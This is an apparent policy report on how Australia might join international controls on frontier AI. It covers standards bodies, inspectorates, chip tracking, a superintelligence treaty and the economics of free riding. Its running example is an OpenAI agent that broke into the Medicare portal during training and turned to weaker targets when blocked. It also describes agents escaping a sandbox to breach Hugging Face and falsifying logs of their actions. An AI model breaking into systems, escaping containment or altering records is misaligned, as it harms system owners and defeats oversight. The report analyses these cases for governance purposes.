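Australia can also set conditions for doing business in the country. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) notes that OpenAI has Australian staff and customers and is helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney. A regulator would therefore have something to act against. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, says the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Parliament could partly answer that objection by tying penalties to worldwide revenue. It could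 also let the regulator suspend a service, although that would punish Australian users as well.

Companies that train models in Australia could face stricter conditions. The committee wants security agencies to have early access to any such model, and the government hopes that local training would bring it more "access and influence". Both depend on companies choosing to train there, and companies regard the country's copyright rules as an obstacle. The early-access condition would have applied to the model that entered the Medicare portal only if OpenAI had trained it in Australia.

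### Where Australia's reach ends

The Medicare incident happened before the model reached any customer. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the same was true of the Hugging Face breach and several incidents that Anthropic disclosed. Rules on products sold in Australia would have missed all of them. The first of the six duties would also cover development, so on paper it applies to an agent in training, but someone would have to see a company's training runs and internal tests to know whether it was complying.

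Australian inspectors have no right to enter an office or data centre in California, but Parliament can make access a condition of selling in Australia, and a company that values the market may agree. The committee proposes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. For training done overseas, it would rely on foreign safety institutes, so even Australia's domestic plan depends on other countries for one of its most important checks.

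Even Britain's institute depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and weak controls on training and internal use. If Britain closes these gaps, Australia could benefit through the memorandum between the two countries' institutes.

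Learning about incidents elsewhere is a related problem. On 18 September, Australian officials were reading news reports about six other incidents that OpenAI had just disclosed overseas, and trying to work out whether the company would soon disclose the Australian one too. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to comment publicly without Australia's consent. A government's interest in keeping its own embarrassing incidents quiet conflicts with its wish for early warning from others.

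Australian law could require any company operating in the country to report serious misaligned behaviour wherever it occurred. Recommendation 3 is broad enough to allow this rule, which would be useful but hard to enforce, because Australia would struggle to discover incidents that a company did not report. The proposed scheme would also not cover a developer with no business in Australia, though its agents can reach an Australian website as easily as OpenAI's did. The Call for Control proposes that governments share reports, which would help with both problems.

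Individuals are the hardest to reach. Kwon appeared before the inquiry, and OpenAI's security team in San Francisco agreed to a call with the Signals Directorate, though it took five days to arrange. If they had refused, Australia would have needed American authorities to help it obtain testimony or records. Extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so the proposed offence might be of little use against an engineer in California unless American law had a similar one. Prosecuting the company in Australia would be more practical, but prosecutors would still need evidence of which precautions OpenAI took during training.

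### Was it just old software and a late email?

A sceptic could say the incident needs no international response. The information had little value, the portal was old, and the warning went to a general inbox. Australia can fix those problems itself with a modern website, a reporting deadline and a proper contact point. The companies have said they would accept the deadline.

Much of this is right. Newer software might well have stopped the agent, as the defences at the Institute of Health and Welfare apparently did. A reporting law could have removed most of the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the break-in and the Australian government did not, and better procedures could have removed most of the nine days that followed. Australia is also responsible for getting better at detecting break-ins on government servers. Marles said the review had found the government's cyber protections to be "really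 good", but Services Australia seems to have learned of the break-in from OpenAI, the agent's developer, 83 days after it happened.

The sceptic's remedies would do much less to shorten the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline normally runs from the moment a company learns of an incident. With a three-day limit, Australia would still have heard only in mid-August, eight weeks after the break-in. Earlier detection depends on how closely a developer watches its agents during training. OpenAI says it has added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet, but Australia cannot independently check how well this works.

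Better websites also would not change how the agent behaved. When one agency's defences blocked it, it moved on to a weaker target. Each site Australia secures makes the next break-in less likely to succeed, but governments, hospitals and companies run far too many old systems to fix them all soon. The more direct remedy is to train agents to stop when a system blocks them, and AI developers do that training.

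One minor incident is weak evidence for any particular international scheme, and the sceptic is right to start with the cheap repairs. But the dates suggest that other countries have a stake in how quickly such incidents are discovered. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had caught the first incident in June and taken it seriously, it might have tightened its controls in time to prevent the second.

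## What could a new international institution do?

A new institution could write common safety rules for frontier AI, check whether states and companies follow them, and call governments together when a model becomes dangerous. The Call for Control names all three functions but leaves their design to later negotiation. Of the more detailed proposals, a standards body that reviews governments' laws could probably start soonest, and it would require little of Australia. It would help with cases like the Medicare break-in only if its standards covered training as well as release.

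### What the Call for Control asks for

The statement, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise. It asks UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". The statement does not call for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, although the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had done so earlier that month.

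The 22 people who signed at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists India among the large AI powers that did not sign. Britain did not sign either, but it may still be interested, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

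By 28 October more than 30 states had joined. Leaders from 31 countries met online that day, and experts from interested states are due to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* reports that the leaders discussed common principles that every state could accept and developers could apply. One of the leaders, President Maia Sandu of Moldova, was dealing with a large cyberattack that AI had probably made easier.

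The experts have a lot to settle. The Call asks companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company cannot place itself under a legal duty, so parliaments would have to act. The signatories did not define a qualified evaluator or sufficient access. If "pre-deployment" means before release to customers, testing would have come too late to prevent either the Medicare or the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has defined a serious incident either. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare break-in as low, so a government could have left it out of a shared register in good faith.

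### Setting standards

A standard gives testers and regulators something specific to check. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, proposed that developers initially isolate advanced models from external networks, under independent oversight (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). An international body would maintain these containment standards and keep a register of significant security incidents, which it would eventually publish.

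The Hugging Face breach shows how detailed such a standard would have to be. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI's agents were in a restricted environment but exploited an unknown flaw in network software to reach a machine with internet access. A rule that only required developers to isolate the model would have changed little. A useful rule would specify how developers must show that the isolation works, for instance by letting outside specialists try to break it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the scientists' letter, thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, but better containment is a sensible remedy even if he is right.

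The institution would not normally have the power to impose its standards, but Australia could include them in the AI standards it plans to legislate in 2027.

### Capability thresholds in practice

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers an agreed response when a model reaches it. To set one, governments have to choose which dangerous ability to measure, which test to use, and what score counts as reaching the threshold.

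The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign organised by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Niki Iliadis and Mark Nitzberg, offers candidates for the first choice, including the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. It deliberately endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. More than 300 prominent people backed its request for an international agreement by the end of 2026, a deadline that governments are about to miss.

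Timing is another difficulty, because developers and governments often discover what a model can do only after it has been trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) explains that regulators therefore use the amount of computation in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), as an early proxy for capability. In 2024 a common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP, which the United States used in an executive order that Trump later revoked. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

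Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed combining the two kinds of threshold. Every model above a certain amount of computation would have to undergo outside testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, a public authority could then block a release or impose fines based on revenue. He designed this for the United States, but an international institution could also use computation to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide what to do next.

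The computation line would need regular revision, and experts disagree about the direction. Belfield expected it to rise, so that it would keep covering only a few leading models. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so an institution that raised the line on schedule could exempt models as dangerous as the ones it was set up to cover. That is a reason to keep the line where it is or lower it.

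### One model, from test result to response

Suppose the institution exists, its members have agreed on a threshold for cyberattacks, and an American company plans a new model. The scores and deadlines below are invented.

1. The planned training run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company notifies the American government in advance and explains how it will contain the model.
2. Partway through training, evaluators give the model 20 attempts at breaking into a copy of a hospital network. The agreed threshold is three successes, and the model manages seven.
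3. Britain's AI Security Institute repeats the test with the same settings and records five successes. A second test is worthwhile because institutes can get different scores from the same model, as the Network's pilot showed.
4. The American regulator tells the institution, which sends every member a confidential warning within 24 hours and convenes them within a week.
5. Governments respond. The United States can order the company to keep the model isolated, if Congress has given a regulator that power. Australia cannot, but the Signals Directorate can warn hospitals and help them patch their systems. An Australian regulator could also refuse to let the company sell the model in Australia until its safeguards improve.
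6. The company strengthens the safeguards, both institutes test again, and members decide whether to lift their restrictions.

Most of this sequence depends on the US government. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, and did not lift the block until 11 October. The third step would fail under a similar block.

The fifth step has a different weakness, because convening governments does not give them anything to decide on. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to help develop international tools for controlling the pace of development, because those tools don't exist yet. The signatories disagree about what the tools should look like. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, told the organisers that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but that a planned approach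 was better than panic in a crisis. By the same reasoning, governments would do better to agree on the response to each threshold before any model crosses it.

Australia would probably benefit more from the warning than from the meeting. Tony Burke estimates that attackers need only hours to exploit a new software weakness, so a week of diplomacy would be too slow to protect a hospital. A warning sent while the model was still isolated could give agencies time to prepare.

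### What inspectors can verify

A country's laws are the easiest thing to check, because they are public. Large data centres are the next easiest, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield estimated that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding these sites by monitoring power use, tracking supplies, requiring owners to report, and listening to whistleblowers. Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites.

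**Chips** are promising because few companies make them. Belfield found that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every new advanced chip a unique number, record each change of owner, and audit a random sample. Chips already sold would be harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues propose using police and intelligence agencies to find them.

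Locating a chip does not show what its owner is doing with it. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late response may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. This protects the company's secrets, but the auditor can't tell whether the chip is training a model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will eventually make it possible to distinguish training from ordinary use. Until then, they think inspectors would probably need continuous physical access.

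Company records could fill part of the gap. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could work inside laboratories, question staff, and use AI agents to search company files for possible violations. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide, which seems plausible for a large project with hundreds of staff. Such inspections would be less reassuring about the behaviour of AI agents, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to falsify records of their actions, according to Trager (2026). Inspectors would need logs that the agents could not alter.

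Several things remain very hard to verify. A researcher can develop a better training method with little equipment, and the only checks Scher and colleagues offer are human ones, such as interviews and whistleblowers. Small training runs, or large ones spread over many sites, are harder to detect than a single huge data centre. An inspector can confirm that a company ran an agreed test, but not that the model would behave the same way if it did not recognise the test. An agreement about chips and buildings would therefore be much easier to police than one about research or a model's goals.

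### Five designs

| Design | Members | Powers | How it checks compliance | What Australia would have to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Undecided; Canada has raised it with the G7 | Evaluates models; probably makes recommendations | Tests before release | A share of the staff and costs |
| Standards body | States that back a founding declaration | Sets standards and publishes which countries meet them | Reviews of national laws; data from developers and computing companies | Matching laws and outside review of its regulation |
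| Certification with trade rules | States that meet the standards | Members restrict AI trade with countries that do not | The same reviews, plus controls on chips and other exports | Limits on some AI imports and exports |
| Inspectorate | States that agree to inspection | Audits data centres and monitors national regulation | Usage reports and site visits | A treaty, fees and inspectors in Australian data centres |
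| Treaty halting superintelligence | Led by the United States and China; open to all | Bans large training runs and some research | Chip tracking, monitored sites and intelligence | Close control of computing and limits on research |

### A technology stability board

In September 2026 Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling an AI safety board on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years. A week later his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 ministers, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The new board had not launched at that point.

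Solomon's proposed board is more ambitious than the Financial Stability Board it copies, which does not approve individual banks' products. He wants the AI board to evaluate models before release and make sure they work as intended. That would require a large technical staff and access to unreleased models, which finance ministries and central banks never had to arrange.

The main question for Australia is whether it would be a member. Australia belongs to the Financial Stability Board, along with the United States and China, but it is not in the G7. An AI board that copied the Financial Stability Board's membership would include Australia automatically, while one that grew out of the G7 would have to invite it. Joining would require little of Australia, since a body that makes recommendations doesn't need a treaty.

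A company or government could also ignore those recommendations. Critics made the same complaint about the Paris Call. Supporters can answer that national regulators would enforce them, as they do in finance. Australia's planned regulator could make the board's tests a condition of selling a model in the country. But this works only in countries with such a regulator, and the United States, where most of the models come from, has so far relied on voluntary commitments.

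### A standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set out the most developed recent proposal in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. He wants a new organisation to write safety standards for AI and check whether governments enforce them, without sending inspectors into companies. International bodies for aviation and shipping already work this way, as does the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and terrorist financing.

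Trager's standards could require states to ban the deployment of models that create serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require states to make companies accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. A company using AI to build the next generation of AI with little human involvement would have to work under strict supervision and be able to stop the process. To check compliance, the body would review each country's laws and executive orders, and collect data from developers and the companies that supply their computing power.

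Australia would have to pass laws that met the standards and let foreign experts judge its regulation. Ministers already plan to do much of the first. Foreign review could be embarrassing, but it would also help Parliament find out whether the new regulator was doing its job.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks any global agreement is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiations would take years while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would enforce existing European law and computer crime laws, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Trager's reply on speed is fairly convincing. He believes an AI body could be running within months. The G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, and the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist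 financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments can set up a new body and enforce existing laws at home, and Spielkamp is right that they need not wait for an agreement to start enforcing.

A more serious doubt is that reviewing laws may not reveal enough. A country could pass an excellent law and enforce it badly, and a reviewer reading statutes would not have found the Medicare break-in any sooner. The data from developers might help, but only if it covered incidents during training and the companies reported them honestly.

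### Certification backed by trade rules

Trager proposes enforcing the standards through trade. The body would certify countries that met them and name those that did not, and members would exchange AI technology only with certified countries. Members could refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through poorly regulated places. They could also withhold exports, such as the machines that print advanced chips from the Netherlands, optics from Germany, memory from South Korea, and other essential materials from Japan and Taiwan.

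He also takes this idea from the FATF, which puts countries with weak controls on a grey list or a blacklist. Members must apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries, and banks often stop doing business there altogether because they fear huge fines and losing access to dollars. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

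Two other proposals use the same bargain. Belfield would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would restrict access to customers instead, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, would open their combined markets only to companies that accepted testing before release and independent audits.

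The comparison with finance has a weak point. Banks obey the FATF partly because they need dollars, and the United States helped create the organisation. In AI, the United States has the most to withhold, but it is also the country most opposed to global rules. Trager responds that American companies depend on foreign machines and parts, and that the United States and China would be likely to join if their trading partners did.

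This design could harm Australia, which has no chip exports it could threaten to withhold and buys nearly all its frontier AI from abroad. If the United States failed certification, a strict rule would require Australia to refuse the American models that its businesses and agencies use. Members could limit the harm by starting with a grey list, under which a supplier would face closer checks before any ban. They could also certify companies individually, so that a careful developer did not suffer for its government's choices, but this would put less pressure on the government.

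### An international inspectorate

An inspectorate would go further and examine what happens inside data centres. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI, while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. The atomic agency that Jonas Gahr Støre has held up as a model has a similar dual role. Belfield would build the new agency in stages from the existing Network of safety institutes. The institutes would first evaluate frontier models, then agree on safeguards through the summits. Monitoring would follow, and inspectors would trial data centre audits last. He warns that this could take years or decades.

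Experts disagree about whether the nuclear comparison is sound. Fortune (2026) published an argument that nuclear weapons are the wrong analogy and the FATF would be the better model, because nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable sites and detectable tests, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Belfield thinks frontier AI resembles nuclear energy in a way that helps inspectors, since it needs rare, costly and highly visible equipment. Both points are partly right, because the equipment is easy to find but the same building can train a dangerous model one week and serve ordinary customers the next. Belfield also concedes that his case weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computation.

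Chatham House, a London international affairs research institute, raises the main political obstacle. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. The privacy-preserving chip checks described above are the best available answer to China's concern, because an auditor would not see the weights or the training processes, but they give the United States no new incentive to agree. They also would not have detected the agent in the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was using its chips for an ordinary training run.

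Australia would need to ratify a treaty, pay a share of the costs and let inspectors into large data centres, including the one that OpenAI is helping to build outside Sydney. It would lose some sovereignty, but fairly little, since it trains no frontier models and has little it would need to keep secret from inspectors.

### A treaty halting superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose the most drastic design. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. That could take decades. Their reason is the risk of human extinction, which they say many experts put at around 10%. They think no government should accept such odds.

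The treaty would set two limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and would train under supervision.

Smaller training runs would face no controls, and people could keep using existing AI systems. The upper limit is very strict, at about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Members would also have to keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about US$500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods could produce more capable models without more computation.

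An executive council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Others could join the council if they had significant power or leverage over AI development. Australia might therefore have to obey decisions it had no vote on. The rules would apply well beyond frontier companies, since a university or start-up could easily own more than 16 advanced chips. Some Australian computer scientists would have to stop their current work. Australia would probably also have to join sanctions against countries that refused to take part. Albanese's suggested pact between Washington and Beijing has a similar structure, but he has not proposed limits like these.

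The paper acknowledges that the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. It also accepts that the political will does not exist today. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes the related objection that even a conditional slowdown needs trust between rivals. Washington would not accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was observing it, and Beijing would hesitate to pause while American companies were ahead.

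Scher and colleagues wrote the verification rules for this situation. The rules would let each superpower gather its own evidence instead of relying on a neutral inspector. This approach is reasonable for large training runs but much weaker for secret research, where a few talented people could make progress that no satellite or power meter would detect.

States would also want to know how the halt could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties he examined set out specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could withdraw earlier with four months' notice, which is less time than Australia usually needs to approve a treaty.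 He based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

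## Would common rules serve Australia better than its own?

Common rules, which several countries agree on and each enforces at home, would probably serve Australia better than its own for testing frontier models and reporting problems with them. Australia's own rules make more sense for how hospitals, banks and employers use AI. Common rules would give Australia more bargaining power and earlier warnings, though the savings for business may be modest. The best argument against joining is that Australia could get much of the benefit of other countries' testing without paying for it.

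### Risks from models built elsewhere

Australian businesses that use a frontier model cannot remove risks that arose in its training. Greg Sadler runs Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for AI safety laws. In EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he compares making local businesses responsible for such risks to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

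The Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent adviser on economic policy, takes the opposing view in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It thinks few of AI's risks are wholly new. AI mostly makes old harms such as fraud easier to commit and more common, so existing laws can often deal with them. In 2024, for example, Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. That approach works when a person in Australia causes the harm, but it is much less useful when an overseas AI agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to enter, as happened with Medicare.

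The Commission allows for exceptions. For example, a vehicle model must meet the Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it, because the government decided that general laws could not deal adequately with design defects. The Commission does not apply this example to frontier AI models, but it fits them fairly well, because they too are imports that may have defects the buyer cannot see.

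In 2025 Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law to assess five threats. Its method came from Britain's National Risk Assessment, according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The experts judged whether the government's measures were adequate, how likely each threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in economic costs. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, gives these results:

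| Threat | Measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely | High impact if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that make errors or invent results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of models with published weights | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

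"Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%, and "high impact" meant at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs. Few experts expected loss of control to cause harm within five years, but 54% thought that if it did, the harm would be catastrophic, with more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs. Their top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities.

Good Ancestors wants an Australian AI Act, and it published the survey while the governing Labor Party was arguing over whether to have one. The experts were not a random sample, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The threshold for moderate harm is low, since one bad software failure at a large bank could cost more than A$20 million. The experts were describing the measures in place in August 2025, before Australia had a safety institute or a plan to regulate frontier developers.

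The survey still identified a real gap. Good Ancestors gave the example of an agent that exceeds its authority by breaking into confidential databases while doing market research. OpenAI's agent did something similar ten months later, although the harm was far below the survey's threshold. The experts' answers support stronger rules for developers, but the published questions did not cover whether Australia should write those rules alone or with others.

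### Bargaining power

ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, writes in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the country has "limited regulatory clout" over AI, in contrast to mining, where it is a major player. A developer that disliked an Australian rule could delay a product in Australia and lose only a small part of its revenue.

The European Union has a much larger market and a law on frontier models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office as well as the public after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before it told Australia. The comparison is suggestive, but the incidents differed, and OpenAI might have told the EU even without a legal duty.

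A small market still has some power to set its own rules. Australia has banned social media for under-16s, and The Point's *Australians want tougher digital duty of care laws* reports that in September 2026 the government was moving to impose a duty of care on digital platforms. In both cases, an Australian regulator can examine the service that Australians use. A training run in California is harder to examine because the developer has to open its records.

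Governments that ask for those records together have a better chance of getting them, since a company can skip one small market more easily than ten. But the company has to believe that they will block its sales if it refuses. If one government lets it keep selling anyway, the others lose much of their bargaining power. Signing the Call for Control does not give Australia this power, because the signatories have not agreed to act together against a company that refuses.

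### The cost of different rules

The Productivity Commission wants Australia to be a "regulation taker", with AI rules that match international standards. Australia imports much of its AI, and most local developers want to sell abroad. Where major economies disagree, the Commission advises adding as little as possible to what they already require. A company could then test and document a product once for several markets.

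The savings for frontier developers may be modest, however. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether companies can comply with each market's rules separately. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents, which costs little compared with building the model. The other side points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each country would be expensive, so European rules may become the global baseline for companies that sign the code.

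Each side is probably right about a different kind of rule. If Australia wanted its own format for safety reports, a developer could comply cheaply. Different safeguards inside the model would cost much more, and the developer might refuse to add them. Common rules therefore save the most when they cover training and safeguards.

They can still be expensive. The Commission cites research on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In one survey, companies with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million preparing for it, and smaller companies faced a proportionally heavier burden. Another study found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market. The Commission acknowledges that most of this evidence is short-term and that companies may have adapted since.

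But the GDPR was a common set of rules for the whole European Union. Its costs are a reason to avoid badly designed or overly broad regulation, whether one country writes it or many do. Rules that applied only to developers of frontier models would spare Australian companies most of these costs, because none of them builds such models.

### Rules written elsewhere

Countries that stay out of negotiations may later have to adopt the rules that others agree on. When the government released its National AI Plan, a Lowy Institute commentary warned that putting off regulation could lock Australia into "frameworks written elsewhere". The Productivity Commission is sceptical of new AI laws at home, but it agrees that a country which takes its rules from others needs strong representation where those rules are written, and it advises Australia to stay active in international forums.

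The Commission thinks AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, but any common standard for frontier models would be AI-specific. If Australia followed this advice, it could help write such a standard and then have to ignore it.

No finished set of rules exists yet for Australia to take. The Commission reviewed all 38 OECD countries in December 2025 and found no consensus. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced 35% of the group's economic output, those with narrow laws 16%, and those with no AI-specific law 49%. It counted American states separately. Countries similar to Australia had made very different choices:

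| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Broad law enacted |
| South Korea | Broad law enacted |
| Japan | Narrow law with few duties and no enforcement measures |
| Canada | Bill introduced in 2022, lapsed before the 2025 election |
| Britain | Private member's bill introduced in March 2025, no second reading |
| New Zealand | No bill |
| Australia | No bill |

Even where countries have acted, few of their rules apply to AI developers. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, and found that sixteen covered at least three of the four. But three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the rules restricted uses of AI nearly four times as often as they restricted its abilities. Authorities therefore usually cannot act until someone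 causes harm.

Australia has therefore lost little so far by not having its own rules, but taking part in international coordination is most useful now, while the important choices are still open. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that bind frontier companies, but can build the practical tools that agreements need to work. For Australia, that could mean designing a shared incident form or a test method. This influence would be modest, and Australia would have to take part to have it.

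### The case for Australian rules

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended that the government pause its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI (Allens, *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, 2025). Its final report instead recommended that agencies first look for gaps in existing law and fill them, if possible with rules that apply to any technology. The government should consider laws specifically about AI only after that.

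The Productivity Commission objected that the guardrails did not account for the protection existing laws already gave, and that they could have treated common tools such as ChatGPT as high-risk in every use. It also objected that they regulated a company's processes, such as testing and record-keeping, without directly preventing harm. When the Commission released its interim report, Commissioner Stephen King warned that Australia could "fall behind the curve" under economy-wide AI rules.

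The Commission estimates that AI will likely add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, though the studies it reviewed varied widely. That figure does not measure how much of the gain Australia would lose by regulating a few frontier developers.

Many business groups agreed with the Commission. The Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council of Australia, Amazon and National Australia Bank all favoured delaying mandatory rules until agencies had finished looking for gaps. Westpac, another large bank, said extensive financial regulation would already cover many uses of AI and that excessive rules would make it harder for Australia to compete.

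Local rules have advantages. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, reviewed its legislation in 2025 and found it largely suitable for products that use AI. Its staff understand those products better than an international AI body would. Different rules also let governments learn from one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states as "important test beds" whose experiments can inform national law. If every country adopted the same bad standard, the mistake would be harder to discover.

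But existing law is less certain than it looks. ADM+S points out that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The Human Technology Institute (2025), at the University of Technology Sydney, argued for a more proactive approach that also shares the gains from AI with individuals. It told the Commission that the government could look for gaps and develop the guardrails at the same time.

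The stronger reply is that no Australian regulator was responsible for general-purpose models in 2025. An agency-by-agency review could therefore find medical devices, aircraft and loans well regulated and still leave out the models themselves. By November 2026 the government had accepted that general-purpose models needed separate rules.

### A worked example of free riding

Free riding means benefiting from others' cooperation without sharing its costs. Suppose ten countries can each fund one unit of testing at a cost of 6. Each unit is worth 2 to every country, including those that paid nothing.

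| Situation | Benefit to the country | Its cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays and nobody else does | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| All ten pay | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| The other nine pay and it free rides | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| The other nine pay and share results only with members | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all ten countries pay, each gains 14. But a government that expects the other nine to pay can gain 18 by keeping its money. A country does better by not paying however many others pay, because its own unit costs it 6 and brings it only 2. If every government reasons this way, none of them tests or gains anything.

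Limiting the results to members makes joining the better choice, because an outsider gets nothing while the tenth member gains 14. Starting the group is still difficult, since two members would each lose 2 and three would only break even. Membership becomes worthwhile once a fourth country joins.

In practice, members can keep some benefits to themselves but not others. An outsider in this example would otherwise receive 18, so joining is the better choice if members can withhold more than 4 of that, or about 22%. Free riding also becomes less attractive if others copy it. If three of the other nine stopped paying because Australia had refused, Australia would receive 12, less than the 14 it would have gained if all ten had paid.

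Real countries differ in size, which makes free riding more tempting for Australia. Britain spends 16 times as much on its institute as Australia does, and would very likely continue testing regardless of what Australia did. But Australia's contribution is so small that staying out would save little.

### Which benefits members can keep

If British testers find a flaw in a model and the developer fixes it, Australians get the safer model too, provided the company sells the same version everywhere. Non-members can also use published reports and testing methods for free. These may well be the largest benefits of joint testing, and members cannot withhold them.

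Members can, however, restrict outsiders' access to confidential warnings, unpublished results and staff exchanges. They also choose which risks and languages to test, and outsiders have no say. They could agree to accept one another's test results, so a company approved in one country would not have to repeat the tests in another.

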